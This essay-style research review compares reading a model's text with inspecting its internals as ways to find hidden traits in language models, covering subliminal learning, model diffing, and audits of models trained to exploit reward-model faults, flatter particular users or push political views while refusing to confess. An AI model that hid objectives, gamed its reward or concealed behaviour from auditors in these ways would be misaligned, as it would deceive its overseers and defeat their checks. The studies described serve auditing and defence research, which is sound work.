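Reading the data can sometimes reveal a hidden trait when the data contains ordinary prose. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a hidden preference answers everyday questions, and researchers remove every answer that seems to refer to the preference. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found subtle traces in the remaining answers, and that people and models could often identify them by reading. This gives some support to Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who suspected that Cloud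 and colleagues hadn't removed every meaningful reference to the trait. Such traces don't explain the results of the experiments with numbers, because that data contained no prose.

#### What a reader of the student's answers can find

The student's own writing, by contrast, often shows the trait, such as a preference for owls. A before-and-after test can therefore detect it if the prompts bring it out, but such prompts can be hard to choose. Feng and colleagues found that many students replied "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned their preferred animal in stories and other everyday answers. The wolf experiment shows that a question that reveals the trait under one system prompt can fail to do so under another.

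A test for any change would probably flag the student too, since further training alters a model's writing on unrelated subjects. But it would probably also flag a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference, so the useful comparison is between those two students. A developer can easily make this comparison, but an outsider usually can't because nobody has trained the second student.

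A model's weights can show what has changed more clearly than its answers do. Amjith and colleagues compared the changes in 30 students' weights with the directions that represent different words inside the model. The student's trait, an animal or a colour, ranked first among 12,688 English words for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. When the choice was limited to 30 animals or colours, the method ranked the right one first for 25 students. Ranking the same options by the probability the student assigned to them as answers put the right one first for at most 17. However, the students were small additions to one known model, and the traits were simple.

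Looking inside the model is less helpful before training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) fed the numbers to the original model and found no sign of the teacher's animal in its activations. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that screening before training missed traits tied to particular words, but that these traits were recoverable from the finished model. None of the study's audits of the finished model detected a behaviour that wasn't tied to any single word.

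## Text analysis compared with looking inside the model

Critics expect to be good at noticing behaviour that can't be seen in any single word. They argue that some traits, such as a habit of ending stories where they began, belong to whole texts, and a reader can find them there. Internal measurements describe parts, such as one neuron or the activations at one token, so critics think anyone who relies on these alone will miss such traits.

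### The argument and the main reply to it

Berry, who built LLMbench to display token probabilities, gives a more philosophical version of the argument. It draws on Paul Ricoeur, a French philosopher of interpretation, who held that a text's meaning lies in front of the text, in the world it opens up for a reader, and not behind it, in the author's hidden intention. Berry concludes that the meaning of a model's text lies in the nearly equivalent alternatives that the model did not output, not in "benchmark scores or alignment metrics".

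This challenges interpretability less than it seems to, because benchmark scores don't measure activations. Berry's close reading also already depends on a measurement of the model, since it uses the probabilities that the model computed for the alternatives it didn't output.

Perlow argues more practically that engineers who can't read the parameters have to learn how models respond to wording instead. They found, for instance, that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt made answers more accurate. Perlow also describes a program by the computer scientist Matt Welsh that consists of an English instruction to rewrite any text to make it suitable for children. Welsh challenged an audience of programmers to write an algorithm that does the same. Perlow thinks rhetoricians and critics are well equipped for this sort of work, but he describes the parameters as unknown territory only "for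 now at least".

The argument about whole texts doesn't depend on the tools being poor, but its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. A model's activations at one token depend on all the text before it. To end a story where it began, the model has to use the opening when it writes the last scene, and it does so through its activations. If this habit recurs across prompts while the instructions stay the same, its cause must be in the weights, so the information is inside the model whether or not anyone can find it.

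A weaker claim, that an investigator might never think to look for the cause, could still be true. The cause might involve thousands of neurons, none of which has a label like "returns to the opening". Experiments can test the weaker claim because it is about people and their tools.

Some traits also depend partly on the reader, as the critics say. Measuring a model's activations could not establish whether a joke is witty without evidence of how somebody reacted to it. But the model's tendency to write jokes of that kind is still a fact about the model.

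The main argument against relying on text alone is that the same text can have different causes. A model may flatter a user because of its training, because its hidden instructions tell it to, or because the user asked for encouragement, and its replies could be identical in all three cases. A developer who wants to remove the flattery needs to know which of these caused it.

A model may also have a trait that does not appear in the text being analysed. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) examined a version of Google's Gemma 2 that other researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. They used two automated methods to compare its answers with the original model's on prompts from real conversations. Both methods detected a side effect of the training, shorter and poorer answers, but neither detected the assumption. The team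 then found that the model had never stated the assumption in any of those answers. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

There is some support for that in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on Anthropic's method of describing activations in prose. The paper reports that the descriptions can mention a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context, but the researchers didn't test the altered Gemma model.

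### How readable models had become by late 2026

Perlow's "for now" claim is partly out of date. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B in 2026, Cammarata treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

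Cammarata thinks that many neurons only seem to have unrelated functions because each neuron's original function expands to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. Its percentages also depend on the threshold below which the researcher ignores activations and on what counts as one function, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% exaggerates the progress.

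Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, conclude in a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, that researchers can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that researchers can describe a model's circuits using as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features.

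Even if an investigator can read each part of a model, there may be too many parts to read. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons available for each token in one model, and the error in its predictions rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and in the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Fully explaining how a large model wrote one sentence could therefore involve a very large number of readable parts. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), adds that outsiders don't know whether the findings apply to companies' unpublished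 designs.

Anthropic's researchers have also returned to studying neurons. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel. The link is clear from what the neuron adds to the output in both cases, which is the name "John". In their second piece, Shone and Dunlap used neurons that respond to harmful text as detectors. These generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

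These results are a better reply to Perlow than to the argument about whole texts, because even a good description of one neuron describes only a part. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides more relevant evidence. Its autoencoder has an entry labelled "model is stuck in repetitive output loop". A single word cannot be a loop, so the entry must respond to a pattern in the preceding text. When the researchers searched a collection for this property, the autoencoder found a text that repeated the French phrase "de la peur et", while a conventional search by meaning found one that mentioned corrupted memory. Measurements at single tokens can thus detect at least one trait of a longer passage, although a loop is much simpler than a story's return to its opening.

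Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its priorities towards catching misbehaviour and finding its causes, and away from explaining whole networks part by part. The shift is partly due to concern about reasoning that models don't write down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

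### Investigators with different access

Researchers can compare the two approaches directly by training a hidden behaviour into a model and asking investigators to find it without telling them what it is. They give the investigators different kinds of access to the model and count how many succeed with each.

#### Four human teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, describes the best-known contest of this kind. They trained a model to exploit known faults in the scoring system used in its training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, the teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Success depended heavily on having samples of that data,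 and the team without them failed.

This result doesn't clearly favour either text analysis or looking inside the model. Training data is text, so reading it is closer to an editor's search for a scribe's source than to measuring activations. But training data isn't the model's own writing, and outsiders rarely have access to it. Four teams are also too few to tell how much the data helped and how much depended on the teams' skill.

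Later work suggests that investigators may need the training data less as tools improve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI investigators examine a deliberately misaligned model and gave some of them prose descriptions of its activations. The investigators with descriptions did better than those without, and could succeed without seeing any of the training data.

#### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They trained separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using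 a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models.

The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The three best tools used only text. In each, a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts, and the model under investigation responded in an unusual format. The success rate was 58.0% when the model under investigation continued raw text outside the chat format, 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message instead of its own, and 51.6% when it continued an answer whose opening words were already in place. An investigator that had to write its own prompts for these tools did no better than with chat alone.

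The five internal tools, which included sparse autoencoders, helped with only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. The worst tool, which pushed a model's activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models gave false confessions and the investigator followed them up.

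Results varied widely between behaviours. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the investigator found this in one of 16 runs on one such model. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to eight by pointing the investigator towards government and regulation. The investigator found the behaviour in 14 runs with another internal tool, which answers questions about activations in words, and in 15 runs with each of two text-only tools.

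Another set of models gave Anthropic researchers nothing but positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped reveal this behaviour. Having the model write the user's messages revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the imaginary users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic. This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding a trait in text after internal methods had failed. However, the revealing text was an imitation of the users in the training data, not the model's ordinary writing, and commercial chat services rarely let customers ask for that kind of imitation.

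#### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They studied 33 models given further training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes, risky financial advice, or number sequences that lead a model to express a love of cats. They ran each model and its original version on the first few words of 10,000 unrelated web texts, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences.

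The differences on unrelated text pointed to the subject of the training, which suggests that the training had changed more than how the model talks about cakes. The researchers converted the differences into likely words, which for the cake model included "culinary". When they added the average difference to the model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, the model began to write text that resembled its training data.

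An AI investigator based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. With the activation results and five prompts, it identified the broad aim for 91% of the models and most of the specific details for 30%. With 50 prompts and no activation results, it identified the broad aim for 39% and most of the details for 1%. The activation results alone were enough to identify the cat-loving model.

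The traces faded when the training was less narrow. In a follow-up on some of the models with false facts, the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, and none of their investigators could then reliably identify even the broad aim of the training. Ordinary training as a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to make everything it writes slightly about the subject of its training, such as cakes. Their 91% is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would explain a broad update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

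#### Why the results differ

| Study | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Samples of training data, among other tools | 3 of 3 teams |
| Marks and colleagues | No training data | 0 of 1 team |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat only | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and the best text-only tool | 58.0% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and an internal tool, on the models where these helped most | 46.9% of runs |
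| Minder and colleagues | 50 prompts | 39% of models |
| Minder and colleagues | Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% of models |

Minder and colleagues had each model's original version and could subtract it from the altered one, whereas the internal tools in AuditBench examined only the altered model. An outsider who has a model's weights but not its predecessor's faces the same limitation as the AuditBench tools. Some of the AuditBench models were also harder targets. Half of their training conversations were ordinary, and this mixture may have blurred the traces that Minder and colleagues relied on.

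The text-only investigators also had different access to model outputs. In AuditBench, the successful ones received whole batches of varied prompts and answers. Minder and colleagues' investigator could compare both versions of the model, but it could send at most 50 prompts, which yields few answers for detecting a change in word frequencies.

In all three studies, the investigators benefited from seeing the training data or something like it. Marks and colleagues gave the training data to some of the teams. In AuditBench, having the model continue raw text worked best on models trained on documents, where it succeeded in more than 80% of runs. This was probably because the models wrote more documents of the same kind. Minder and colleagues used activations to generate text that resembled the training data, which the investigator then read.

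These studies don't test stylometry or textual criticism directly, because nobody in them calculated Burrows' Delta or compared variants. The text-only investigators were mostly AI agents asking questions, and their success depended more on getting the model to write something revealing than on interpreting the text well.

Investigators sometimes misinterpreted the text. One AuditBench model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, a pattern that is visible only across the whole conversation. Some investigators received summaries that described the rising enthusiasm, but they mistook it for sycophancy. A practised critic might have done better, and so might a newer model, since Haiku 4.5 is small and more than a year old. But a newer model would also help an investigator interpret activations.

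### Methods that combine the two

A sparse autoencoder trained on one model's activations can also be used to analyse text that another model wrote. Jiang and colleagues fed documents from many sources to Llama 3.3 70B, which they called the "reader model". They used an autoencoder trained on the reader's activations, with about 61,500 labelled features, and recorded which features became active anywhere in each document. This gave every document a list of labels, so the researchers could count how often each label occurred in different models' answers. The method is much like counting words, but it counts concepts instead. It also works on text from closed models, because it uses only the reader's activations.

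In a comparison with nine other leading models of 2025 on the same 1,000 prompts, Grok-4 was 20 percentage points more likely to point out ambiguities and 46 points more likely to invite the user to continue the conversation. One prompt described only a carton but asked how many eggs had left "the basket". Grok-4 objected that there was no basket and answered several versions of the question.

The method also helped find a habit of Tulu 3, an open model, and its source in the training data. In that data, certain features of the prompts tended to occur with an entry for "hope" in the answers. The researchers read the examples and found mathematics answers that included the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then gave Tulu 3 new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes for programming questions.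 A related Llama model never used it. A language model that searched the same data for correlations had missed this one. The autoencoder found the correlation, but people had to read the examples to identify the phrase and run an experiment to confirm the habit.

Jiang and colleagues found that autoencoders revealed larger differences between models than language models did when those read the answers directly, and at a half to an eighth of the cost. Kempf and colleagues improved the language model readers and found the two methods about equal. They had each method propose differences between two models' answers to 1,000 prompts, then checked the proposals on 500 others. If a proposed difference $h$ applied to $m$ of $n$ pairs of answers and pointed to the right model in $c$ of them, then

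$$\text{frequency}(h) = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(h) = \frac{c}{m}$$

Frequency and accuracy can differ widely. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the proposal that it gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, because few of the model's answers contained such advice. A reader who sampled 20 answers could easily have missed the harmful advice, which was the most important thing about the model.

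The methods described the same differences in different ways. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite began using more tables, the language model readers identified the use of tables to organise information, while the autoencoder detected more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that produce a table. The readers also detected that the Qwen model's answers had become much shorter (from an average of 496 tokens to 68), but the autoencoder method missed this.

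Those results give limited support to the argument about whole texts, since length belongs to a whole answer and a table is more than its punctuation. But a word counter can measure length, and the autoencoder measured the activations of a reader model, not those of the models being compared. The method also recorded only whether a concept appeared somewhere in an answer. This discards length and order, so that choice, rather than the activations, may explain some of what the method missed.

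An earlier system, *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), uses no activations. It tries to turn users' impressions of models, such as "Llama is friendlier", into measurements. GPT-4o reads pairs of answers to the same prompts and proposes scales on which they differ, for example from formal to friendly. Two other models then judge which answer in each pair is further along each scale. Each judge compares the answers in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The system drops scales on which the judges barely agree or the models barely differ, then looks for new scales in the pairs whose answers the remaining scales can't tell apart.

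In real conversations, the scales correctly identified which of two models had written an answer 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They predicted which answer the user had preferred 61% of the time. That is less accurate than the best trained classifiers on their own tests, but a person can read the scales and disagree with them.

Dunlap and colleagues also compared their system with 200 human annotators, who in an earlier study had read answers by humans and by GPT-3.5 and reported ten differences. The system found most of them, including GPT-3.5's formality and lack of emotion. It missed that GPT-3.5 made up facts and took questions literally where people inferred a hidden meaning. Readers can notice these differences only by comparing the answer with something outside it, such as the facts or the questioner's likely purpose. The researchers attribute the misses to weaknesses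 in GPT-4o, the model that proposed the scales, and a current model might not miss the same differences.

### An experiment that could settle the claim

A fair test of text analysis against internal methods would need traits that belong to whole texts, and critics and stylometrists to look for them. Researchers could train one set of open models to end stories with an image from the first scene, and another to answer objections in essays by repeating the disputed claim. A third set could have a local habit, such as overusing one uncommon word, which both approaches should find. A fourth could make an unspoken assumption about the user, which internal methods should be better at finding. Each set would need comparison models trained on the same amount of similar text without the trait, so that researchers could count false alarms.

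The training would have to cover a wide range of subjects and include at least as much ordinary text as text with the trait. Otherwise the models might carry the artificial traces that Minder and colleagues found, and the interpretability researchers would win too easily.

Four teams would then examine every model without knowing which traits the researchers had chosen. Critics would read each model's outputs, and stylometrists would count features of the same outputs. Interpretability researchers would receive the activations and weights of the altered and original models, but no outputs. This restriction is artificial, since they normally read outputs too, but without it nobody could tell which source had helped them. The fourth team would have all of this material. Every team would have the same number of hours and would state the trait as a prediction about the model's responses to new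 prompts. Judges could then check each prediction without knowing which team had made it.

Comparing the two methods reliably requires testing enough models. Suppose, with invented figures, that the critics find the trait in 24 of 40 models and the interpretability researchers find it in 12. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21, so it probably isn't due to chance. If the figures were 6 and 3 out of 10, the margin would be about 42 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

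Even a clear win for the critics would have two possible explanations. The trait might be undetectable in the activations, or the interpretability researchers might not have known what to look for. To test which is right, the interpretability researchers could be told the trait and allowed to train a probe on labelled stories. The probe should have to predict a new story's ending from activations halfway through, before the closing image appears. If it succeeded, the critics' advantage would have been in noticing the trait, which is valuable but doesn't mean the trait exists only in the text. If it failed, that would be some evidence that the trait is undetectable in the activations, though a better probe might still succeed, or the ending might not be determined until the model reaches it.

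Planted traits also start as written instructions, so they tend to be traits that are easy to put into words. A second round could therefore use models with no planted traits but with public training data. The teams would report whatever they found, and the researchers would count only findings that held on new prompts. The researchers could then look for a source in the data, as Jiang and colleagues did with "I hope it is correct".

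A smaller trial could start immediately, because Sheshadri and colleagues have released all 56 of their models. Two of the 14 behaviours develop over a conversation. In one, the model grows more enthusiastic, which the AI investigators mistook for sycophancy, and in the other it becomes increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Researchers could give a few critics transcripts from those models and from an unaltered Llama, then compare the critics' success rate with the published results for each internal tool.
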